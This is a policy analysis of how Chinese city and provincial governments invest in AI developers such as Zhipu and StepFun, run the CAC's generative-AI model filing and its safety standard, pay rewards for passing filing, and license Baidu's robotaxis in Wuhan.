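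The ministry's list also predates today's most important developers and does not include Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun or DeepSeek. Yet the central government now treats at least DeepSeek as a leader. Xi Jinping invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with prominent entrepreneurs in February 2025.

### Zhipu and its many local shareholders

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, has taken money from more local governments than most. Caixin Global (2025) lists the investors for the first half of 2025, and Global Neighbours' *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* gives several of the amounts:

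| 2025 | Investor | Million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| March | State companies of Hangzhou and its Shangcheng district | over 1,000 |
| March | Huafa Group, owned by the city of Zhuhai | 500 |
| March | Chengdu High-Tech Zone | 300 |
| April | Beijing's AI industry fund | 200 |
| July | Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, Shanghai | 1,000 |

The total of 3 billion yuan is consistent with the "more than 3 billion" reported in TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*. Shanghai's investors had paid only the first part of their 1 billion yuan when they announced the deal. They also agreed to build AI infrastructure with Zhipu in the city, so the investment was meant to secure local activity as well as shares.

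Other local bodies also invested in Zhipu, including a development company from Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, according to DIGITIMES. Chongchuan, a district of Nantong in Jiangsu province, invested through a state fund that was two years old when Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In Nantong government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026), the district announced the listing as the fund's first. According to Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), the listing put Beijing at the forefront of the global race in large models.

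The local stakes in Zhipu are small. Investors valued the company at more than 20 billion yuan in September 2024. If its price did not fall after that, 3 billion yuan of new money could have bought at most about 13 per cent of it, divided among five cities. The founders and their allies controlled almost 37 per cent of the votes in April 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*. The company's December 2025 notice to the Hong Kong exchange, issued under its formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, lists three executive, three non-executive and three proposed independent directors. It does not state which shareholders nominated the non-executives, but even if all three represented local governments, they would hold only a third of the seats.

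MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that listed in the same month, relied much less on the state. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which compares the two prospectuses, calls Zhipu a "state-fund darling" and finds that MiniMax sought less government money. MiniMax's large investors before the listing included subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. StepFun, also in Shanghai, is more like Zhipu. In January 2026 it announced a funding round of more than 5 billion yuan, with money from a Shanghai state fund, Pudong Venture Capital, Xuhui district's investment company and state investors from Wuxi and Xiamen. Pudong district's venture company therefore has stakes in two competing developers.

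Local governments can profit greatly from such investments. RTHK (2026) reported that by June 2026 Zhipu's shares had risen more than tenfold since the listing. If Beijing's AI industry fund paid no more than the listing price and kept its shares, its 200 million yuan investment was worth at least 2 billion by then. A regulatory penalty that lowered the share price by a tenth would have cost the fund at least as much as it had invested.

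### How guidance funds work

Much of the local money comes through guidance funds. A government commits capital to a fund, a manager raises the rest from state companies, banks or private investors, and the fund buys stakes in firms. Local governments have often required the fund to invest a multiple of their contribution, called the reinvestment ratio, in local firms or in firms that set up a local branch. With a ratio of 1.5, a city that contributes 100 million yuan can expect the fund to invest 150 million in such firms.

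*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) compares these government funds with private venture capital funds in China. It counts about $184 billion of government investment in nearly 10,000 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or about $19 million per firm. Government funds were spread more widely across the country than private ones. They also chose firms that looked weaker beforehand but then grew faster than those chosen by private funds. Private funds tended to invest in firms after government funds had, especially when a firm looked weak and its local government had invested in it directly.

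The economists attribute this to investors' lack of information about distant firms. Local officials know the firms around them, so outsiders can take their investment as a sign that a firm is worth a closer look. But a local government also controls land, permits and contracts, so private investors may follow because they expect it to support a firm it partly owns. The two explanations are hard to separate because governments do not choose firms at random and a weak firm can grow quickly simply because it starts from a low level. Only the second explanation gives investors a reason to expect lenient inspection, and the study does not measure inspection.

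In January 2025 the central government set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with about 60 billion yuan. The Ministry of Finance and MIIT oversee it. According to American Affairs, provinces that want national capital usually have to commit some of their own, though the terms vary. Central policy therefore increases the number of local governments with money at stake in AI firms, and once a province has committed money, its officials need to show results. Hangzhou, which has more AI firms than most provinces, is building a $13 billion state fund for everything from chips to applications. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) quotes an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show, but provinces and cities also compete to invest in those enterprises.

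The central government has tried to stop local governments using these funds to lure firms away from each other. In the same month that the central government set up the national fund, the State Council's general office told governments not to create investment funds to attract business. It also encouraged them to lower or abolish reinvestment ratios, and it tightly limited new funds created by counties.

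All the investments in Zhipu in the second table came after this guidance. They do not necessarily break it, because several of the investors were state companies rather than guidance funds, and the guidance mainly concerns why governments create a fund and what conditions they attach. But a city barred from using one type of fund can still invest in many other ways. Shanghai's deal, which combined shares with a promise of infrastructure in the city, had much the same effect as the practice the State Council wanted to end.

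### Investor, regulator and customer

Local governments are more than shareholders in AI firms. Cheng and Lim describe the state as having three roles in its relations with these firms: investor, regulator and customer. They use this division to argue that the state influences private firms mostly through minority stakes, money and negotiation, contrary to the common view of Chinese AI firms as instruments of a central plan.

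State investors can gain influence out of proportion to their shares. When a China Mobile subsidiary bought shares in iFlytek, the agreement gave it a seat on a new strategic committee that advises the board on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities. China Mobile also has a representative on the board, but it promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. At Ping An, the chairman of Shenzhen's investment company sits on the board and the strategy committee. Ping An reported that it had adopted all of the committee members' suggestions in 2024.

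Cheng and Lim also describe ties to the state that don't involve shares. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have sat in China's national legislature or its main political advisory body, where they could propose policies that suited their companies. In the ten champions with no recorded state stake, such ties may matter more than equity.

In this account, local governments regulate more through subsidies than penalties, and they sometimes relax or delay rules for firms they want to attract. The evidence comes from a few cases, including Wuhan's permits for Baidu's driverless taxis. Meituan, a food delivery company, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 but received formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. Shaanxi province let JD.com test delivery drones in 2017, two years after signing a cooperation agreement with the company, and the regulator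 made the project an official national pilot in 2018.

The drone cases are weaker evidence of lenient enforcement than they first appear. China had few specific national rules for commercial drones in those years, so the two localities were largely deciding for themselves what to allow, and the national regulator later approved it. The cases also do not show that shareholding matters. Local governments helped both firms, but Cheng and Lim's table lists no state equity in JD.com, and they report no stake in Meituan held by Shenzhen.

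Cheng and Lim's evidence on the state as a customer supports a different conclusion. Huawei provides cloud services to the Sichuan provincial government under a 2024 contract. It must return or destroy all government data when the contract ends, and the penalty for breaching confidentiality is 30 per cent of the contract's value. If it fails to report a major security incident promptly, it must refund all payments received and pay a further 20 per cent. Yitu accepted similar limits when it sold a facial recognition system to the railway police in Nanjing, and had to hand over the source code for the custom-made parts.

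These are severe terms for a local government to impose on a national champion. They fit the idea that a government is stricter when it would suffer the harm itself, since a leak from Sichuan's cloud would expose Sichuan's own files. Two contracts cannot show how often governments enforce such clauses. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that undisclosed data agreements may exist, and they do not claim to have found every channel of state influence or measured its effects.

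The state's role as a customer also gives it influence over Zhipu. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications firms, most of which are state-owned in China, and other public-sector clients provided 43 per cent of the company's revenue from models installed on customers' own computers, according to prospectus figures reported by ChinaTalk. Public clients can insist on security tests before they buy, but they can also become dependent on a supplier once its models are installed.

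### Does the shareholder also enforce the rules?

Most of Zhipu's local shareholders have little power to enforce safety rules against it. A developer submits its public-facing models to the cyberspace office of its home province, which for Zhipu is Beijing. Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Nantong can lobby for the company and could inspect a local subsidiary or the local use of a product, but they do not approve its models.

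The Beijing city government owns a stake in Zhipu and is the first to review its models. The Shanghai government has the same two roles at StepFun. In both cities, the officials who manage the investment do not work for the cyberspace office, and a district investment company has no authority over a provincial regulator. But the city's party committee has authority over both the company and the regulator. A party secretary who wants the investment to succeed could ask inspectors to be patient without putting the request in writing.

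Evidence from older industries suggests that state ownership could weaken local regulation. In He and colleagues' study of rivers, officials pressed private polluters but had no significant effect on the few state-owned ones in the sample, and coal-mine deaths rose when provinces both managed the mines and influenced the inspectors. But a city that owns 1 per cent of Zhipu has far less at stake than a province that ran a mine, and it shares any fall in value with the founders and other investors.

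No public case shows a local government using its regulatory powers to protect an AI developer in which it owned shares. This is weak evidence of good conduct, since those involved would have strong reasons to hide it. Comparing how one regulator treats different developers could be more informative. If ownership softened enforcement, the Shanghai cyberspace office would probably treat StepFun more leniently than MiniMax, which has taken less state money, when both break the same rule. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it would be difficult to do well with so few developers in each city.

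The shares may also matter less than they seem to. Shanghai gains from MiniMax's taxes, jobs and reputation even if it owns none of the company. If a city would protect a firm anyway, buying 1 per cent of it does not make the city a worse regulator, though it may make the city slightly more worried about the firm's performance.

### What a shareholder can see

State shareholding arguably improves oversight. An inspector sees what a company submits, often long after it has made its plans, whereas a state director hears about the plans while the company can still change them. iFlytek's strategic committee, for example, discusses research priorities, which could include whether to build a more dangerous model or spend more on testing. If the central government's main difficulty is that it doesn't know what firms are planning, appointing a state director is an easy way to find out.

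A shareholder's right to inspect a company's records depends on the size of its stake. Chinese company law lets shareholders of a joint-stock company inspect its account books once they have held 3 per cent of the shares, individually or jointly, for 180 days. At a valuation of 20 billion yuan, 3 per cent of Zhipu would have cost 600 million yuan. Zhuhai, Chengdu and Beijing's AI fund each invested less than that, so by this estimate none of them could have demanded access on its own. Even with access, a shareholder would learn what the company spent on computing and staff, but very little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

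The information also has to reach a regulator. A director nominated by a city investment company is supposed to protect the developer's value and usually owes it a duty of confidentiality. If he learned of a serious flaw, he would have to report it against his employer's interest. A local government that knows more about a developer and gains more from it may just be better at hiding problems from the central government, as cities did with their air-quality figures.

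The golden shares avoid part of this problem, because the CAC controls the fund that holds them. The regulator gets its information directly, and a 1 per cent stake gives it little financial reason to be lenient. Cheng and Lim find that such arrangements often include access to the board. But their examples are subsidiaries of large internet platforms, and they trace the idea to a 2013 party proposal for state media firms that were being restructured. This origin suggests that the central government designed golden shares to control content, rather than to address product safety or severe risks.

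Zhipu has taken a good deal of local government money, and it was the only Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments at Seoul in 2024. This is slight evidence against the view that state money makes a developer careless, though Zhipu signed before any of the 2025 investments.

### DeepSeek, Manus and the central government

Local governments have less say over a company once the central government regards it as strategic. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, has plenty of state money to invest, and Zhejiang province was reportedly screening the company's potential investors in early 2025, so one might have expected the city or the province to take a share when DeepSeek finally accepted outside money in 2026.

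Company records suggest that neither took a visible stake. In the first round, a partnership created for the investors received about 8.52 per cent of DeepSeek, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund bought about 0.28 per cent directly, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek Completes Its First Funding Round"). Tencent held more than a third of the partnership, and the battery maker CATL about 12 per cent. Together with NetEase, JD.com and several named investment firms, they held more than 99 per cent of it, so a city fund could have held only a tiny share in its own name. Liang led the round himself, which protected his control of the company, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

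The second round, in November, valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan. The new investors' partnership received 17.3 per cent of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Two state-backed investors, China Mobile and a company under Citic Securities, each contributed about 7.7 per cent of the partnership's money. That gives each roughly 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek, more than five times the national AI fund's stake after dilution. China Telecom also invested. Yicai Global names no city or provincial fund among the investors, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes the state participants as some of the country's most powerful institutions.

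The pattern is consistent with central bodies investing in the most strategic firms and local ones not doing so, but two funding rounds at one company are too few to establish a rule. DeepSeek had more offers than it needed and may have preferred investors who could supply customers or computing power. Local governments may also have invested through the private funds on the list, whose backers do not appear in the records. Either way, Zhejiang's interest in DeepSeek rests mainly on taxes and prestige rather than a visible shareholding.

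Central control is clearer in the case of Manus, a company that makes an AI agent. Its Chinese founders moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, a route that ChinaTalk calls the "Manus maneuver". In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for reportedly more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to reverse it.

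The process took about four months, even though the company was no longer based in China. Central agencies can evidently act quickly against a prominent AI firm, and against its shareholders' financial interests, when they care enough about the outcome. However, the purchase was unusually easy for them to notice because Meta had announced it. A skipped safety test would be harder to notice because the developer would not announce it.

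## The filing of generative AI models and local rewards for passing it

Before launching a public chatbot, a developer must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's provincial office reviews the model first, and then the national office reviews it again. Some cities pay firms that pass, and Beijing and Shanghai publicise how many have done so. A city therefore has reasons to want firms to pass a review that its own provincial office helps conduct.

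### Which services have to file

The 2023 generative AI rules require filing from services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, reports that in practice this covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided firms through the process. Some people in the industry said officials had also asked for filings for products meant only for business customers. The rules do not cover a model that a developer keeps in its laboratory, however capable it is.

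An older procedure, algorithm filing, dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. It covers the software that ranks search results, fills video feeds and assigns delivery orders. A firm must submit a description of its algorithm and a self-assessment on a national website within ten working days after launch. The law firm Han Kun confirmed in an April 2026 overview of Chinese AI regulation that this duty also applies to services that generate text, speech or images. Chatbot developers therefore usually go through both procedures, which Chinese lawyers call a "dual" system.

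Registration (*dengji*) is for services that run directly on a model someone else has already filed. A travel company that connects its booking assistant to a filed model would register the assistant with the local CAC office, without needing national approval. The line between registration and filing is not always clear. Mercedes-Benz built its in-car assistant with a model from Douyin, the Chinese sister company of TikTok, but completed the full filing in Beijing. Mercedes had presumably altered the model, though officials may also have wanted to look more closely at a foreign company.

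### Two rounds of testing

A developer starts by notifying the cyberspace office of its home province, which gives it a form. Guangzhou's industry bureau explains the remaining steps in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* (roughly, "Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration"). The developer tests its own model and writes a safety assessment report, which it submits with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also has to describe its training data and explain how the model works.

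The firm must supply two kinds of test account, one with its filters on the model and one without. Officials can therefore see both what a customer would see and what the model produces by itself.

The provincial office then checks the documents and tests the model. If it finds a problem, it tells the firm what to change, and the firm corrects the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once satisfied, the provincial office sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. The firm must start the whole filing again if it fails at this stage. If it passes, it receives a filing number, which it has to display.

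This last rule reduces the value of local leniency. If a provincial official lets a weak model through and the national CAC then rejects it, the developer has to start again, so an official who wants a local firm to succeed would do better to find the faults first.

It is less certain that every province tests models. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded the documents, so practice may differ between provinces. Some lawyers also said that the CAC had outsourced testing to other institutions, which they could not name.

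It is also hard to say how long filing takes. The 2022 algorithm rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete application, but Guangzhou's guide sets no limit for large models. The time depends mostly on how many rounds of correction a model needs, and according to Bit Wise, some firms could be stuck repeating corrections for a long time.

Registration requires much of the same paperwork, including the blocked keywords and test questions, but not a safety assessment report. The local office decides the case alone.

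### What the safety standard covers

Officials and firms now work from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax are among the organisations that helped draft it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A firm has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

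| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

Breaches of socialist core values include inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting separatism and spreading pornography. Together with discrimination, they account for 850 of the 1,130 prescribed questions, or 75 per cent. The firm can choose how to distribute another 870 questions. The rules for blocked keywords are weighted even more towards these two groups. A firm needs at least 10,000 keywords, including 200 for each kind of breach and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the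 other three groups have no minimum.

At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to answers before filtering, which is presumably why officials ask for an account without filters. A model can pass even if one in ten of its answers is forbidden, because the developer's filters are supposed to catch those answers.

A developer must have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, its history, and its heroes and martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a model that refuses every sensitive question cannot pass. The threshold for training data is higher than for answers, with 96 per cent of items having to be acceptable in a manual check of at least 4,000. A developer also may not use a source if more than 5 per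 cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

Part of the standard covers product safety and cybersecurity. Developers must check their code for vulnerabilities and their models for backdoors, watch for attacks through user prompts, and keep the training system separate from the one that serves customers. Firms that offer medical, financial or counselling services need protection suited to the risk. But these rules mostly require firms to have procedures, and the 31 risks that determine the pass rate nearly all concern content. The 31 risks do not include help with building weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of human control.

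The standard's stricter parts may not bind firms tightly. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts how far officials can enforce them while Chinese developers compete so hard and release new models so quickly. The standard is also recommended rather than compulsory, as the T in its number indicates, although a firm that ignored it would find it difficult to file.

### A licence or a formality?

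Angela Zhang and Matt Sheehan disagreed about how much power filing gives regulators. Zhang, relying on lawyers' observations, wrote that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had made filing work like a licence by refusing to accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety. If Zhang is right, a city could protect a favoured developer quite easily because the check is light and local, whereas if Sheehan is right, the central government can keep any public-facing model offline.

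The wording of the law supports Zhang's account. The 2023 rules require developers to follow the 2022 algorithm-filing procedure, which a firm can complete after its service has gone live. But Bit Wise found that regulators had added a second, much harder procedure without writing it into the rules. This large-model filing involved repeated testing before launch, while algorithm filing remained largely a formality. One lawyer commented that practice had come first and formal law-making might follow. If Bit Wise is right, Zhang and Sheehan were describing different procedures.

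This explains Sheehan's description better than Zhang's, because firms submit algorithm filings through a national website and Zhang wrote about local offices. Her account better fits the registration that local offices now handle alone, or provinces whose offices only forwarded documents. Sheehan also commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, so it is not fully independent of his view.

Later official statements support Sheehan on filing. In *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), the Beijing city government said the Mercedes-Benz assistant was "recommended for filing by Beijing" and then passed a review by several national authorities, including the CAC. It called the assistant "approved for operation", which suggests that filing is more than a formality.

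Zhang's description nevertheless applies to a growing part of the market. The national totals, from CAC figures, are:

| Date | Filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 follow from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Those for June are in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) (roughly, "988 Generative AI Services Filed by 30 June"). The most recent are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) (roughly, "Notice on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026"). In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 services and the national CAC accepted 133 filings, so 63 per cent of new services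 went through registration, the lighter process.

Local registration is less alarming than it sounds, because every registered service is supposed to run on a model that has passed the national test. The local office alone decides whether the product built on that model is acceptable. A companion app for teenagers and a tax calculator could use the same filed model and carry very different risks. The central government has kept the decision to itself for some products. The latest filings include three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human personality.

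### Cash for a filing number

In December 2025, Chongqing offered 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) to any firm that obtains its first large-model filing from the national CAC. The offer is the first item in the city's software policy, *重庆市进一步推进软件和信息服务业“满天星”行动计划若干政策* (roughly, "Policies for Chongqing's 'Starry Sky' Software Plan"), which runs until the end of 2027. Five city departments issued the policy, but the city's cyberspace office was not among them. The Commission of Economy and Informatization is responsible for the reward.

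Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, made a larger offer in June 2024. Under the rules, which the technology news site Laoyaoba published in full, a firm can receive up to 1 million yuan for a first large-model filing and up to 200,000 yuan for a first algorithm filing. The district and the city split the cost equally. The fivefold difference independently supports Bit Wise's account, since local officials apparently also thought large-model filing was much harder than algorithm filing.

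A filing also qualifies firms in Haizhu for two other subsidies. A firm with a large-model filing that opens a new subsidiary in the zone can recover up to 60 per cent of the subsidiary's rent, capped at 800,000 yuan a year. Firms with either kind of filing can claim up to half the cost of improving or running their models, capped at 1.5 million yuan a year. Firms can also qualify for this second subsidy with annual revenue of 20 million yuan, so a filing lets a start-up with hardly any customers claim the same support as an established company. A firm that received the maximum under all three headings would get 3.3 million yuan in its first year.

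Beijing gave the incentive to customers. Its 2024 model vouchers repaid up to half of a customer's bill, but the city's application guide required the model to have completed filing with the national CAC. A customer with a bill of 1 million yuan could get 500,000 back only if the model was filed, so a developer without a filing would have had to halve its price to compete. Hangzhou's higher voucher rate for firms that build on certain filed models has a similar effect.

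### Do the rewards help or harm oversight?

These schemes spend local money on a result that only the central government can grant. Chongqing pays nothing to a firm that fails the central review, even if the firm has impressed city officials. The rewards also encourage firms to file. Bit Wise predicted that the difficulty of filing would push some developers toward business customers or foreign markets, where they could avoid it. A payment of 500,000 or 1 million yuan offsets part of the cost of filing and staying in the public market. Local governments protected firms in other industries from central rules, whereas here they are paying firms to comply with one.

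As with city shareholdings, the worry is that the first reviewers answer to the same city leadership as the officials who promote the industry. In Shanghai, the city's cyberspace office, which does the first tests of local models, also signed a plan to help their developers. The plan, *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023) (roughly, "Measures to Promote Innovation in Large AI Models"), carries the names of five bodies, including the Commission of Economy and Informatization.

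The rewards are better seen as a sign of what the city's leaders want than as a financial reason for leniency, and the reviewers have likely noticed that sign. The reviewers receive none of the money, which comes from the city. The amount is also trivial to a leading developer, since local state investment in Zhipu in 2025 was about 6,000 times Chongqing's reward.

Publicity about filing counts sends the same signal. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the city government reported more than 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total. Shanghai's science commission listed 137 filed models among the city's results in its science and technology report, and Xinhua listed both cities' filings as local strengths. Each model that passes now adds to a count that officials can cite as evidence of success.

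A city cannot invent its number of filings as it can its air-quality readings, because the national CAC grants each filing and publishes the list. But it can still present its share favourably. Beijing also claimed in its article to have 35 per cent of the national total for filings and registrations combined. The city had 30 per cent of filings and, at the end of 2025, 34 per cent of registrations (147), so its combined share should lie between those two figures. It may have used an older national total for part of the calculation.

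A more serious problem is that all passes count equally and earn the same reward. A firm gets 500,000 yuan whether its model barely reaches 90 per cent or gives no forbidden answers. However, Chongqing and Haizhu pay only for a firm's first filing, which removes the temptation to file many slightly different versions of one model.

### Is the national check independent?

Local pressure can do little harm if the national CAC actually repeats the test, but if it mostly trusts the province's findings, a lenient provincial review would decide the outcome. The CAC's workload is a reason to worry that it does. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up, when it had approved fewer than 200 models in total. It approved an average of 37 a month in 2025, and 133 in September and October 2026, or about 66 a month. Putting the standard's 2,000 questions to each of those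 133 models would have produced 266,000 answers in two months. Software can mark most of them, but someone has to review the doubtful ones.

The central government has its own reasons to speed up filing. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised to improve the process and reduce its cost to firms. The same lawyer said the agency was considering reserving thorough review for high-risk models. The growing use of registration looks like a partial step in that direction. If checks have become lighter since then, national policy explains the change at least as well as local promotion does.

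Rejection rates would be the most useful evidence, but the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which about 45 per cent had filed. The remaining 55 per cent is not a failure rate, because research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and some of them probably never meant to release their models. If none of those 60 had filed, about 56 per cent of the others would have done so. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a developer can't really fail, since it can adjust its model and try again.

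### Where firms file

If filing were known to be easier in some provinces, developers might move there to file. A firm applies through the CAC office where it is based, but a large company could set up a subsidiary in another province and file there.

The distribution of filings shows no sign of firms moving to file. Beijing had 325 filings by 28 October 2026, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026; roughly, "Beijing Adds Six Filed Generative AI Services"). Shanghai had 213 two weeks later, according to Eastmoney's *上海市新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026; roughly, "Shanghai Adds Six Filed Generative AI Services"). Beijing's share of the national total is about 26 per cent and Shanghai's about 17 per cent. Beijing also has nearly 30 per cent of China's AI companies, by Khanal and colleagues' figures, so firms seem to file where they already are. The comparison is rough because most AI companies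 do not develop their own models, and it would not reveal a handful of firms that moved.

Provinces differ more in registration, where the local office makes the final decision. Guangdong had only 47 registrations by 20 April 2026, about 9 per cent of the national total, though an official there said the province had a quarter of China's core AI industry. Beijing already had three times as many in January. By 19 November it had 352, including 106 it announced in one day, according to Yicai's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) (roughly, "Beijing Adds 106 Registered Generative AI Services"). A week later Shanghai had 278, according to Yicai's *上海市新增14款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) (roughly, "Shanghai Adds 14 Registered Generative AI Services"). The two cities probably have half to two-thirds of all registrations.

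These gaps show that local offices work differently, but not which ones are lenient. Guangdong may reject more applications, or it may make less effort to find services that should have registered. A high count in Beijing could come from easy approval or from officials who pursue unregistered apps. The same count could result from good or bad oversight, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of safety.

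### Penalties for services that skip the procedure

Local offices also have to deal with firms that never apply. In April 2025 the CAC started a national campaign against the misuse of AI, including unregistered services. By June, Shanghai's office had taken down about 2,700 AI agents, removed more than 820,000 posts and penalised more than 1,400 accounts, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The Shanghai campaign covered six kinds of violation, including apps that digitally undress people and tools that clone voices without permission, so the totals do not show how many services the office removed for lack of a filing or registration. In November the city had app stores take down 54 more apps and penalised three websites that had refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese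 government's broader crackdown* (2025).

This is real enforcement by a city with a strong interest in promoting AI. Shanghai's clean-up orders covered Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, which are among the best-known internet companies to have developed in the city. But the platforms mainly had to remove other people's content and tools. No published case involves a penalty against a leading model developer, either because the leading developers had all filed or because no office wanted to punish one.

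The timing also suggests that local governments were responding to the centre. Shanghai acted during a national campaign and reported its results using the campaign's measures, much as mayors cleaned up the stretches of river that the environment ministry measured. The CAC ran another campaign in 2026, and its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin for July. Registrations then rose from 68 in May and June to 133 in July and August and 224 in September and October, while new filings rose only from 120 to 133. Fear of removal may well have led more firms to register with the local offices, but easier approval could also explain the increase.

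Unfiled services are fairly easy to find, because a live service must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. A customer or competitor can notice a missing number and complain. But nobody outside the government can see how strictly an office tested a model that has one.

The CAC could settle much of the question of whether local promotion has weakened the provincial tests, because it knows which models each province forwarded and which of them failed the national review. If the tests have weakened for this reason, models from places that reward filing should fail the national review more often than models from elsewhere. The CAC could also compare Chongqing's models from before and after December 2025, when the city's reward began. It has not published its review results by province.

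## Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

A chatbot needs approval from the national CAC before the public can use it, but a driverless taxi can carry passengers once a city agrees. Baidu, one of the first national champions, runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go, and Wuhan let it build its largest driverless fleet there. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of the cars stopped in traffic. Within a month, the central government had reportedly halted new permits across the country.

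### Who grants the permits

MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport wrote the national rules for testing driverless cars on public roads in 2021. Their consultation draft left provincial and city departments to write the detailed rules and run the tests. In Xiamen's draft rules for 2026, for example, which are based on the final version, the city's industry bureau coordinates, its transport bureau supervises commercial services, and its traffic police issue temporary number plates and handle accidents. Each office has one of the three ministries above it, but all three offices belong to a city government that wants the industry to grow.

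A company usually starts with road tests, moves on to trial services, and then applies for "demonstration operations". The carmaker Xpeng received a demonstration licence in Guangzhou in October 2026. The licence lets the company charge passengers, and this stage is the final major test before full commercial approval, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

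In November 2023 four ministries also announced a national pilot for which they would choose the vehicles, but it required a safety operator in the driver's seat, as the law firm Han Kun explained. A company that wanted to run taxis with nobody at the wheel therefore had to rely on a city.

The transport ministry accepted this. Its December 2023 guidelines, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), let fully driverless taxis use remote safety operators instead of people in the car if the city government consents. The company must have at least one remote operator for every three cars.

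### Why Baidu's largest fleet was in Wuhan

Wuhan started early, working with MIIT, a central ministry, to build a test zone for connected vehicles in the city's economic development zone. Chen Li said in a 2020 presentation on the project that it had helped the city obtain what he called the world's first licence for commercial driverless services on open city roads.

Hubei Daily's *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城* (2024) (roughly, "Wuhan Races to Become the World's Leading City for Autonomous Driving") reports that Wuhan was the first Chinese city to issue a policy for commercial pilots with fully driverless cars. By the end of 2023, it had opened 3,379 kilometres of road to self-driving cars across 12 districts, more roads and districts than any other city in the country. The area had more than 7.7 million people.

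Wuhan also allowed driverless cars to cross district boundaries and use the airport expressway, and in February 2024 Apollo Go's cars began to cross the Yangtze. A Baidu manager told the newspaper that the bridges had doubled the service's area and the population it could reach. By October 2024 Apollo Go had more than 400 fully driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Xinhua's *China's burgeoning autonomous driving industry fuels robotaxi use, development* (2025). At peak times each car made up to 20 trips a day, enough to cover its costs.

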